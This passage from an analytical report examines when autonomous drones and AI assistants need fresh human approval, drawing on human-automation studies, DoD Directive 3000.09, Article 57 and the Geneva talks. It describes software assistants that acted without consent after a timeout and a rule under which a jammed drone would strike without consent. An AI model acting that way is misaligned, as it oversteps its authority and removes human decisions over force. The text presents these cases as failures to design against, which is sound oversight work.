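An operator can also read a request and accept a bad plan because it looks convincing. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that people who often played computer and video games were more likely to trust the planner too much. The system performed 10% better with gamers he had prompted to start with lower trust than with those he had prompted to start with higher trust. This complicates the earlier finding that gamers worked well with the planner. Someone may answer every prompt because they are attentive or because they are inclined to agree, and the number of answered prompts doesn't distinguish between the two.

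More recent evidence from outside the military suggests something similar. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people oversaw an agent built on a large language model as it carried out everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent drafted a plan and then executed it step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much participants took part in each stage.

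Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during execution. But it did not align their trust with whether the result was correct, possibly because wrong plans still looked plausible. It also demanded more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. The design is relevant because it separates approving a plan from supervising its execution, as a drone operator would. The study is less informative about a rapid stream of requests, and nobody in it was under attack.

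### How much scrutiny does a fresh approval add?

When a plan changes and operators don't reliably answer requests to approve it again, the effect depends on what the vehicles do without an answer. The MIT system used management by consent, so its vehicles kept to the last approved list of tasks until the operator approved a new one. Ignored prompts therefore delayed new tasks but did not release any the operator had not seen. Under management by exception, in which vehicles proceed unless the operator objects, the same inattention would have let through many plans that nobody had read.

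The obedient operator approved every plan in 27 sessions, usually in less than half a second, which is too short to read anything. If an armed force kept only a list of approvals, even a complete list, it could not tell this operator from a careful one. It would learn more from the time spent on each plan and the share of plans the operator changed. Instructors could also insert flawed plans into training missions and count how many the operators rejected.

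The number of requests also matters, because an operator must divide limited attention among them. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a link returns after jamming and 12 requests arrive together, one of which would do serious harm if approved. The operator has one minute and cannot tell in advance which one is harmful. A careful review takes 20 seconds and catches the problem 80% of the time, while a glance takes almost no time and catches it 20% of the time.

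The operator can review three requests carefully and glance at the other nine. The chance of catching the problem is

(3 ÷ 12 × 0.8) + (9 ÷ 12 × 0.2) = 0.35

If the software sends only three requests and the harmful one is among them, the operator can review all three carefully, and the chance of catching it rises from 35% to 80%. The software may hold back the harmful request, but on these figures sending three is still better as long as the harmful one is among them more than 44% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.8).

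That advantage depends on how well careful reviews find the problem. The pilots' results suggest that they may not find it reliably, particularly when the goal is sensible and the problem is how the software will carry it out. If a careful review caught the problem only 40% of the time, even an operator with just three requests would approve the harmful plan more than half the time.

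## When should a vehicle ask for fresh approval?

Operators have limited attention and miss some of the problems in the plans they review, so a vehicle that asks about every change wastes many of its requests. But a vehicle that never asks may do things its operator would have refused. Designers have to decide which changes need a new decision from the operator and what the vehicle should do while it waits.

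### Four arrangements

When a vehicle finds a reason to change its plan, it can do one of the following:

- ask, and keep to the old plan until the operator agrees
- announce the change, and proceed unless the operator stops it within a set time
- proceed, and report afterwards
- fall back to a safe action that someone chose in advance, such as circling or flying home

Asking and waiting is management by consent, and announcing is management by exception. Both need a working link.

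*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) ranks spacecraft from 0 to 5 by how much they decide for themselves, and three of the four arrangements appear on its scale. At level 0, a spacecraft can only switch itself to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 3, it proposes mission plans and waits for the ground to approve them, but deals with faults without asking. At level 4, it carries out its mission plans and reports the results. A drone could use different arrangements for different decisions, as a level 3 spacecraft does.

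No level on the scale lets a spacecraft announce a change and go ahead unless someone objects, perhaps because spacecraft are often out of contact. Even with a good link, the lack of an objection could mean that the operator agrees, is busy or never saw the message. At a minimum, the waiting period should start only after the ground station confirms that it has displayed the announcement.

People may also be slow to object. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices supervising an exploring robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. An armed drone flying smoothly to the wrong area would give no such sign. A more experienced participant waited 10 to 20 seconds to see whether a stuck robot would free itself, by which time a ten-second countdown would have expired.

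For the three drones, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Change | If the link works | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| New times or routes within the limits | Proceed and report | Proceed and report later |
| Two similar unarmed drones swap tasks | Proceed and report | Proceed and report later |
| The drones drop a low-priority task | Announce, and proceed unless stopped | Proceed and report later |
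| The armed drone takes a different task | Ask and wait | Fall back |
| A strike on a new target | Ask and wait | Do not strike |

The drones can simply announce the dropped task, because a mistake would be annoying but they could probably still correct it. They should ask for approval before the swap involving the armed drone, because an operator who missed an announcement would have allowed the swap by doing nothing.

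### What should trigger a request?

The software also needs a way to recognise the changes that call for a request. Here is how six possible triggers would handle the armed swap at minute 15 if the link were still working:

| Trigger | Would it catch the swap? |
|---|---|
| A fixed interval of ten minutes | Only at minute 20, after the drones had swapped |
| A plan at least 10% better | Yes, because the swap scores 16% more |
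| Drift from the operator's intent | Probably, but the request would be about the radar |
| A limit about to be crossed | No |
| A changed target or weapon role | Yes |
| A change that cannot be undone | Not at first |

A fixed interval is the simplest trigger, but it interrupts the operator when nothing has happened and may come too late when something has.

The 10% gain that normally triggers a prompt in OPS-USERS does not measure risk. If the swap had scored 205 instead of 220, the gain over the approved tasks would have been only 8%, and the software would have sent the same missile to the same place without a prompt.

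The threshold can also fail when the mission gets worse but no alternative is much better. The radar cut the approved plan's score from 240 to 190. If the best alternative had scored 195, the software would not have prompted the operator, who might have preferred to cancel a mission that had become much more dangerous. The experiments do not show whether 10% is a good figure, because Cummings and colleagues replaced the threshold with prompts at fixed intervals.

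Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, propose asking for fresh approval when a route no longer matches what the operator wanted. The operator chooses a mixture of three adverbs, "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently", each shown as a colour. The software gives every route a colour based on its costs. If an enemy moves closer to a stealthy green route, the route may turn red. The operator then sees the old and new routes together and decides whether to switch.

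The software compares the route's costs with the operator's choice by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. Suppose an operator wants a slow but well-hidden route, and 0 is the best cost and 1 the worst. In a simplified version with two objectives, that choice might correspond to costs of 0.8 for time and 0.2 for exposure. An enemy then moves closer and raises the exposure cost to 0.8:

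similarity = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.8² + 0.8²)) = 0.86

With a threshold of 0.9, the software would prompt the operator. But if a route starts with costs of 0.4 and 0.1 and both double, the software does not prompt, because the proportions are the same and the similarity stays at 1. A designer who used this trigger would need another check on the size of the costs.

Shaikh and Goodrich add a trigger for when a new route passes an obstacle on a different side, since an operator may care which side of a town a vehicle passes even if the costs are similar. Operators can also pause the robot and change its route at any time. To avoid irritating people, the design allows only one prompt of either automatic kind between regular timed prompts, so a serious change soon after a minor one would have to wait. Shaikh and Goodrich had planned a user study but had not yet run it,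 so there is no evidence about which triggers people find useful.

A vehicle should ask about a limit while the operator still has time to keep it within that limit. Drone 2 must leave the crossing at about minute 38 to land with enough battery. If the operator usually takes two minutes to reply, the drone should ask by minute 36 at the latest. A useful request would offer choices within the limits, such as going home now or waiting two more minutes. By minute 39, every choice would break a limit.

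Other kinds of software often ask for approval before making changes that cannot be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that software agents always get approval before deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally not before reading files or searching the web. It also recommends more scrutiny of actions that affect other people or that the agent has not taken before in that context. For a drone, irreversible actions include striking a target and flying too far to return on its remaining battery.

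A change can also become irreversible gradually. At minute 16, the drones could have easily reversed their swap. By minute 31, Drone 3 had spent most of its time over Area B, and no order could undo whatever people there had seen or done in response.

### An illustrative rule

Targets and weapon roles are easy to put on a list of changes that always need a request. For other changes, designers could weigh the benefit of asking against the cost. A simple version, which is an illustration and not an established standard, uses five quantities:

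- p, the chance that the operator would refuse the change if they understood it
- r, the chance that the operator spots the problem when asked
- L, the loss if a change the operator would have refused goes ahead
- c, the cost of the operator's attention
- d, the cost of the delay

Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. A request prevents the share r of that loss but costs c + d. The vehicle should therefore ask if

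p × r × L > c + d

Suppose p = 0.1, L = 50 and c = 1.

| Situation | p × r × L | c + d | Is asking worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator (r = 0.9), short delay (d = 2) | 4.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Distracted operator (r = 0.5), short delay (d = 2) | 2.5 | 3 | No |
| Attentive operator (r = 0.9), jammed link (d = 20) | 4.5 | 21 | No |

Under jamming, waiting is never the best option with these numbers, because it adds a loss of at least 20 and even a perfect operator could prevent a loss of only 5. That leaves proceeding with the swap, which has an expected loss of 5, or falling back. Drone 2 could fall back by flying around the radar to Area B, leaving the armed drone at the crossing. This detour is better than the swap if it results in a loss of 3, but worse if the loss is 8, perhaps because Drone 2 would have to skip half the search.

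A fallback is also worth considering when the link works. Under the rule, the vehicle should not ask the distracted operator, but making the change without approval still has an expected loss of 5. A fallback with a loss of 3 would be better than either asking or proceeding.

The numbers are hard to estimate, especially p. If the software could predict which changes the operator would refuse, it could avoid proposing them. Designers could estimate p from exercises by counting how often operators refuse each kind of change, but they would have little data on rare changes. Halving p to 0.05 reverses the answer for the attentive operator, because the benefit falls to 2.25.

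Operators also sometimes refuse good changes. Suppose an operator wrongly refuses one good change in ten, and each mistake loses 10 points. This reduces the benefit of asking by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 points. With an attentive operator, asking then gains 3.6 points and loses 3.

The vehicle should not apply the rule to each request separately, either, because every extra request lowers r for the others.

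### Robots that choose when to ask

Two studies from 2026 tested robots that make similar choices. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a simulated person what went wrong. The robot loses 1 point for a repair, a further 10 if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%.

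A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should expect to lose 7.0 points by acting and 5.4 by asking, so it should ask. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, it should expect to lose 3.0 points by acting and 4.8 by asking, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is about 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 point and falls to 24% if the penalty is 6. With a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

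Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six small, openly available AI models that interpret images and text. None adjusted its rate of asking to match the cost. Three always asked, whatever the cost, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their diagnoses were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs. This advice would also suit drones whose planners use language models, although the study did not test the strongest models and had only 35 or 36 test cases for each type of failure.

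The robot also had a third option, which was to consult its own force sensors for a penalty of half a point. This was the best choice for four of the six models once the penalty for asking a question reached 6 points. Similarly, a drone could check a suspected radar with a second sensor, or ask a neighbouring drone, before interrupting the operator.

The wording of the reply also mattered. When the simulated person described the problem in everyday language instead of using the names on the robot's list, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. An operator who types "keep the one with the missile where it was" might be misunderstood, so buttons with fixed choices would be safer.

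Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to predict two things: whether a robot could make progress alone, and whether a person's help would be useful. Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked photographs of objects it had found. Each completed three ten-minute sessions:

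| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed thresholds | Alerts from the trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | 0 | 17 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |

The fixed thresholds triggered an alert when the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in 10 seconds. The trained software did better with fewer alerts, partly because it tended to ask when help was likely to work. This suggests that software can estimate something like r in practice.

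But the software learned to ask for help when it was stuck, and its training rewarded progress in exploring. A drone trained this way would not ask about the armed swap, because both drones are making good progress. It might also learn to stop asking if a careless operator approved everything, because asking would never change the outcome.

### What if nobody answers?

Adjustable autonomy is the study of machines that change how much they decide for themselves, for example by handing a decision to a person and sometimes taking it back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe learned how difficult this is by using such a system themselves, as they describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). In 2000, about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California had software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered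 people to give presentations.

The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user didn't reply, Friday waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

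Scerri and colleagues concluded that the software should plan a sequence of steps. For example, it might ask the user, postpone a meeting once to allow more time, ask again and only then decide. They compared sequences by the expected quality of the decision minus the harm caused by waiting for it, allowing for the chance that the user replies in time.

That chance is missing from the illustrative rule above. Suppose an operator's decision is worth 10 points, the drone's own decision is worth 6, and waiting costs 1 point a minute. The drone asks and waits up to two minutes. There is a 70% chance that a reply arrives, and if it does, it arrives after one minute. The expected value is

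0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 7.5

Asking is better than deciding at once, which is worth 6 points. If jamming cuts the chance of a reply to 10%, the value of asking drops to 4.5 points, and the drone should decide immediately. With these numbers, it should ask only if the chance of a reply is above 40%.

How long the vehicle should wait for a reply depends on how the harm from delay grows. Scerri and colleagues show that it should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement. If the harm grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment, that point never comes, and a vehicle that was right to ask should keep waiting. For a drone, the harm rarely grows so steadily, because its battery eventually forces a decision.

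Giving the operator more time to reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. It makes little difference when the operator is almost certain to answer soon or almost certain not to answer. Drone 2 could provide that time by circling outside the radar's range, though this would use some battery.

Higher stakes may not always call for more questions. When the researchers varied the cost of rescheduling a meeting, Friday asked most often at intermediate costs. At low costs, it decided alone because its mistakes did not matter much. At very high costs, it could safely conclude that it should not reschedule. A drone could likewise often reject a very costly change without asking the operator.

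The improved assistants ran around the clock for months. They monitored nearly 700 meetings, handled many of them without help, and never repeated the first version's serious mistakes. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so their assistant wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting. But the assistants worked in an office, where nobody was trying to stop users from replying. An enemy can cut off a drone operator, and would presumably do so when the drones most need an answer.

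### Why consent to use force is different

The illustrative rule should not decide whether a vehicle asks before using a weapon. Suppose a drone has found what it takes to be an enemy vehicle. There is a 1% chance that the operator would refuse the strike, the loss from a wrongful strike is 1,000, and r is 0.9. With a working link and a delay cost of 2, the benefit of asking is 9 and the cost is 3, so under the rule the drone asks.

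Now the enemy jams the link, which raises the loss from delay to 20, so asking is no longer worthwhile. The expected loss from firing is 10. If the loss from letting the target escape is 15, the drone should fire without consent under the rule. The jamming has removed the human decision, even though nothing about the target or the people near it has changed.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when operators are careless. If an operator approves everything, r is close to zero, and under the rule asking is pointless. That may be correct for a change of route, but for a strike, carelessness is a reason to give operators more time, fewer requests and better information.

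Both problems rest on the assumption that the operator is only there to catch errors. An operator who consents to a strike also personally decides to use force and answers for that decision. A designer who, months earlier, chose a loss of 1,000 made a different decision, without knowing who would be near the target.

Scerri and colleagues offer a useful model for treating consent as fixed. Their users could forbid an action however highly the software rated it. Some barred their software assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others from deciding certain things alone. The software then had to find the best plan with no chance of taking a forbidden action. This also ruled out earlier steps that could lead to a situation where every available action was forbidden. If a munition cannot abandon its final dive, a ban on striking without consent would therefore also keep it from starting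 the dive until it had consent.

OPS-USERS also kept weapon release outside its trade-offs, and in the experiments permission to fire came by text message from a simulated command centre.

The strongest objection to always requiring fresh approval is that the delay can get people killed, for example if a drone waits for consent while a rocket launcher prepares to fire on friendly soldiers. But an operator who foresees such a case can consent in advance to a strike on a particular target, in a particular place, until a particular time. A person then still makes the decision, and the drone does not fire if the conditions no longer hold. Whether the law or military policy requires this is a separate question.

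### Approving the detour partway

The fictional evacuation story by Hepworth and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether a vehicle had approval. The vehicle carrying the wounded soldier had orders to report any deviation that would add more than 5% to the travel time, along with a recommendation.

In the first change, the vehicle slows down because it is raising more dust than expected, which makes it easier to see. This adds 2% to 3% to the journey time. The vehicle sends a short message, and the commander acknowledges it and agrees that the change fits the order. Proceeding and reporting works well here. But three slowdowns of 3% would add 9% without any one of them passing a 5% threshold, so a threshold like this should count the total added since the approval.

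The 7% detour around the fallen tree is harder to classify. In its first message, the vehicle reports that the detour is required to stay concealed, that it increases the risk of a mechanical problem, and that the casualty is stable. When that message fails, the vehicle sends a second one reporting a communications dead zone and sets off at once. The commander replies "Detour approved" when the vehicle is already partway through the detour.

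Taking the detour seems the right choice. The soldier needed surgery, and the vehicle could not know how long the dead zone would last. Under the illustrative rule, proceeding was better than waiting because delay risked serious harm and a reply was unlikely.

Whether the reply was an approval is less clear, partly because the order required the vehicle only to notify the commander, not to wait for permission. This suggests that the vehicle needed no approval and the reply only acknowledged a report. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as seeking guidance on actions beyond what the commander had approved, and call the detour "originally unapproved". Their account suggests that the vehicle exceeded its authority and the commander accepted this afterwards.

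It also matters whether the commander could still have refused the detour, because the longer the vehicle's message takes to arrive, the less the commander has left to decide. Suppose a detour around a tree takes 12 minutes. If the commander refuses after two minutes, the vehicle drives two minutes back, having wasted four. If the commander refuses after ten minutes, the vehicle wastes 20, when it could have finished the detour in two more. In both cases it ends up in front of a tree it cannot pass.

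The message also gave the commander few options. It described the detour as "required", although the commander might have preferred to risk the faster route across open ground or send soldiers to clear the tree. The order had called for a recommendation, which is more useful when it includes the alternatives.

The reply is therefore best understood as an acknowledgement of the part of the detour the vehicle had already driven, by which the commander accepted responsibility for it, and a weak approval of the rest. The approval was weak because refusing would have made little sense unless the commander knew of some new danger ahead.

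The record should distinguish approval before a detour from notification afterward. An entry that reads "detour approved" would suggest that the commander decided before the vehicle left the track. A more accurate entry would state when the vehicle started the detour without a reply, when the commander learned of it, and what the commander could still change at that point.

The commander could have avoided most of the difficulty by adding to the order, "If you can't reach me, take any concealed detour of up to 10%, and stop under cover if you need more." This would have approved the 7% detour before the vehicle set off, so the later message would only have needed to report it.

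## What do law and military policy require when a plan changes?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets United States policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest published version (2023) calls for enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

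Under this clause, a weapon may not continue without requesting operator input, so one that has lost its communications link must stop. But a jammed weapon may still finish an attack that stays within its constraints.

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only a time limit. Suppose an operator gives a munition ten minutes to destroy a truck in a valley, and after six minutes the truck drives out of the valley and the munition follows. Under the 2012 wording the munition still has four minutes, but under the 2023 wording it must break off or ask the operator because it has left the intended area.

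### Which changes the clause covers

The clause governs attacks on targets, not every change of route, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms at all. The clause would treat events in the three-drone mission like this:

| Event | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Drone 1 starts two minutes late | No, because Drone 1 is unarmed |
| Drone 2 flies around the radar | No, because Drone 2 is unarmed |
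| Drone 3 swaps tasks and flies to Area B | Probably not, because no attack has begun |
| Drone 3's missile follows a truck out of the area the operator set | Yes |

Other parts of the directive are more relevant to the swap. They require the interface to make clear which actions the system will perform and to give the operator "transparent feedback on system status". An operator could argue that a preview did not meet these requirements if it did not indicate that a swap was possible. The argument is weaker once the link is down, because the interface cannot show information it has not received.

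The 2012 version also had a rule specifically about lost links. If an uncrewed vehicle carried a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, designers had to ensure that the weapon would not select and attack new targets by itself when communications failed. The 2023 version has no such rule.

The omission may matter less than it seems. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires senior officials to approve most weapons with such a mode before formal development and again before fielding. But the officials can approve such a drone, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, so what used to be a design requirement for one class of weapon is now largely left to the reviewers.

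The directive also requires fresh approval in some cases, but for weapons rather than missions. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. A software update that let armed drones trade tasks might require a new review, but each swap the drones then made in flight would not.

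### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the clause on unfinished engagements remains, and the 2023 wording is still the best available guide.

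The memorandum could support either keeping the clause or loosening it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that must stop or ask for instructions fits that definition well. But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. An official who wants to deploy a weapon quickly might see the clause as one, because it takes a lot of testing to show that a weapon reliably recognises when it has left its constraints.

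In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, argued that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing them. He added that allies might respond by closing bases or airspace to U.S. forces. He asked the secretary to explain by 26 June, among other things, how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

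### The Senate's draft defence bill

Congress could put some of these requirements into law, which a defense secretary could not rewrite. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the draft would require of autonomous weapons:

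- human operators can supervise them
- operators can intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its target selection

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It repeats the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision with that aim.

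After a departure, investigators could use the records to see whether a weapon attacked the target its operator chose or a substitute, and why. But the requirement covers target selection, and the swap did not involve selecting a target, so the drones would not have to record why the armed one went to Area B. The swap might not appear in the repository either, because the designers intended the drones to trade tasks.

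It is less clear how the supervision requirements would apply to a weapon out of contact with its operator. Read strictly, they might rule out any attack an operator could not stop, including the last seconds of many homing missiles' flight. A looser reading would require only that the weapon have controls for an operator to intervene, even if the enemy is jamming them. The directive's clause is clearer, since it requires a weapon to stop if it has left its constraints and cannot contact anyone.

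The committee's text is not binding until both chambers pass a common bill and the president signs it. The draft would also require a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Pentagon is already setting up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 with plans for talks with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December. According to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if no legislation passed. Congress had therefore apparently not settled the provision on the command by the end of November, and the final wording on supervision and records may differ from the committee's.

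### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

International law also requires attackers to respond to changes. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. The United States has not joined, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that:

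- the target is not a military objective
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does
- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage

A new route or a late arrival does not trigger this duty by itself, but a bus pulling up beside the target might, even if the weapon is following its approved plan exactly. The article's first paragraph is broader and requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, so it could apply to flying an armed drone over a populated area before anyone decides to attack.

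The word "apparent" makes the rule hard to apply to a commander who cannot reach the weapon. The commander may know that the bus has arrived but be unable to stop the attack, or may not know that anything has changed. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2005 study of customary law, described a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. Under either wording, a commander whose link has failed does not break this rule by not sending an order that could not arrive.

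The article also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, which limits its leniency toward anyone who launches a weapon into jamming. A commander who expects to lose the link should therefore consider before launch what could change while the weapon is out of contact and how the weapon would respond. The longer the expected loss of contact, the more of the commander's duty has to be carried out before launch. Possible precautions include a shorter flight, a smaller area, an automatic abort if the target has moved, or a different weapon.

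Software could help by aborting the attack when its camera detects a bus near the target. But the treaty places the duty on people, so the software is best seen as a precaution they have chosen, and it may fail. If it does not recognise a bus under camouflage netting, the question is whether the commander was reasonable to rely on it.

### Checking a target again

Armed forces have procedures for keeping target selections up to date. A Joint Chiefs of Staff manual covers how U.S. forces select and validate targets before an attack. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the manual's warning that careless work can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions."

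In older public editions of the U.S. joint targeting publication, JP 3-60, staff continue to validate planned targets while a mission is under way. They check whether a target still serves the objectives, whether its location is correct, and how the attack would affect other friendly operations. For targets that appear at short notice, Air Force doctrine uses six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew that loses track of a target may have to fix it again, or even find it again, before going on.

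A swarm could follow the same sequence, but then software would decide whether the tank it has just found is the one it lost.

The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the U.S. Air Force revised its targeting publication to match an updated JP 3-60, with 50 revised definitions, recent changes to dynamic targeting and new requirements for reducing civilian harm.

SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, cites a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 on the new joint doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but has not released. According to the post, commanders would supervise strikes that AI recommends and could veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each one in advance, as they did before. If that is accurate, the doctrine allows management by exception for some uses of force. The post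 is a secondhand account, so it can't establish what the doctrine requires when a target moves or a link fails.

### The tank formation that scatters

In a Just Security scenario, a brigade's drone swarm arrives after the tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier has scattered. The directive and the treaty can give different answers about whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

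At launch, the brigade has selected what the directive calls a specific target group. The directive's examples of these discrete groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The swarm therefore starts the mission as a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review.

Once the formation breaks up, the answer varies from tank to tank:

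| What the drones find | Does the original selection cover it? |
|---|---|
| Four tanks still together where the aircraft saw them | Yes |
| A tank that left alone while a drone kept it in view | Probably, because it is still the object the operator selected |
| A tank of the same model, found in a wood after the drones lost sight of the formation | Doubtful |
| A tank that was hiding in the wood before the formation arrived | No |

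The drones may be unable to tell the last two cases apart. Suppose ten tanks scattered into an area where five others of the same model were already hiding, and all 15 are equally easy to find. A drone that identifies targets only by model would pick a tank from the original formation two times out of three. It would also in effect be attacking a type of target, which does not count as a specific group under the directive.

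The best argument for letting the swarm continue is that the operator's purpose has not changed. The brigade wanted to destroy that formation, tanks scatter when they expect an attack, and a commander who launched the swarm presumably knew this. The swarm also searches only a limited area. If scattering cancelled a target selection, an enemy could defeat every such weapon by scattering its vehicles.

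On the other side, Just Security says that searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. The operator judged one group of tanks in one place, given its surroundings at the time, and no one has judged a single tank somewhere else, such as beside a farmhouse.

The area where the tanks could be grows with the square of the time since the sighting. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area would be about 20 square kilometres. Limiting the search area reduces the number of unrelated vehicles the drones might meet, but some of the original tanks may have left it.

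A commander could deal with much of this in advance by authorising the drones to attack any tank they have tracked continuously since the formation split, and requiring them to ask before attacking any other tank or leave it alone. The operator's selection would then still apply to particular tanks, but some tanks would escape.

Whether the selection still covers a tank does not determine whether attacking it is lawful. An enemy tank is ordinarily a military objective, so destroying one of the five unrelated tanks might breach the brigade's orders or the weapon's approval without breaking the law of war. The drones could also follow one of the original ten continuously and still have to call off the attack because the tank has parked beside a crowded shelter. A tank may even belong to the brigade's own side. Recognising its model does not always show which side it belongs to, because Russia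 and Ukraine both use tanks of Soviet design.

If the drones select among unrelated tanks, the swarm is acting as an autonomous weapon under the directive. A commander who planned for this would need a swarm with senior approval for that use. If nobody planned for it, the clause on unfinished engagements is more relevant. The drones cannot complete the engagement the operator intended, so they should stop or ask the operator.

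### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2016 its members set up a group of governmental experts, which decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The 2025 version of the group's negotiating draft, known as the rolling text, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures such as limits on targets, duration and area. For an adapting swarm, the limits on duration and area would matter most, since they would determine when an earlier target selection stops being valid.

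According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states told the group in a joint statement in September 2025 that the draft was a good enough basis to begin negotiations. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the main goals, including the UN's target of a binding instrument by 2026, remained unmet, partly because states disagreed over how to define the weapons.

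The ICRC wants binding rules that would constrain adaptation more than the U.S. directive does. Its 2021 position would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it would:

- restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
- limit the duration, area and scale of use
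- allow use only where civilians and civilian objects are not present
- require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time

Under these rules the swarm could attack tanks in an empty desert, but it would have to stop if the tanks scattered into a village. The supervision requirement would be hard to meet under heavy jamming. Supporters of the rules might consider that a good reason not to launch, but a military facing an enemy with strong jammers would object that the requirement gives the enemy a reason to jam.

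The United States has generally opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law applies. Russia has also maintained that existing law is enough. U.S. policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and some senior officials have argued that the country may have to develop them if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

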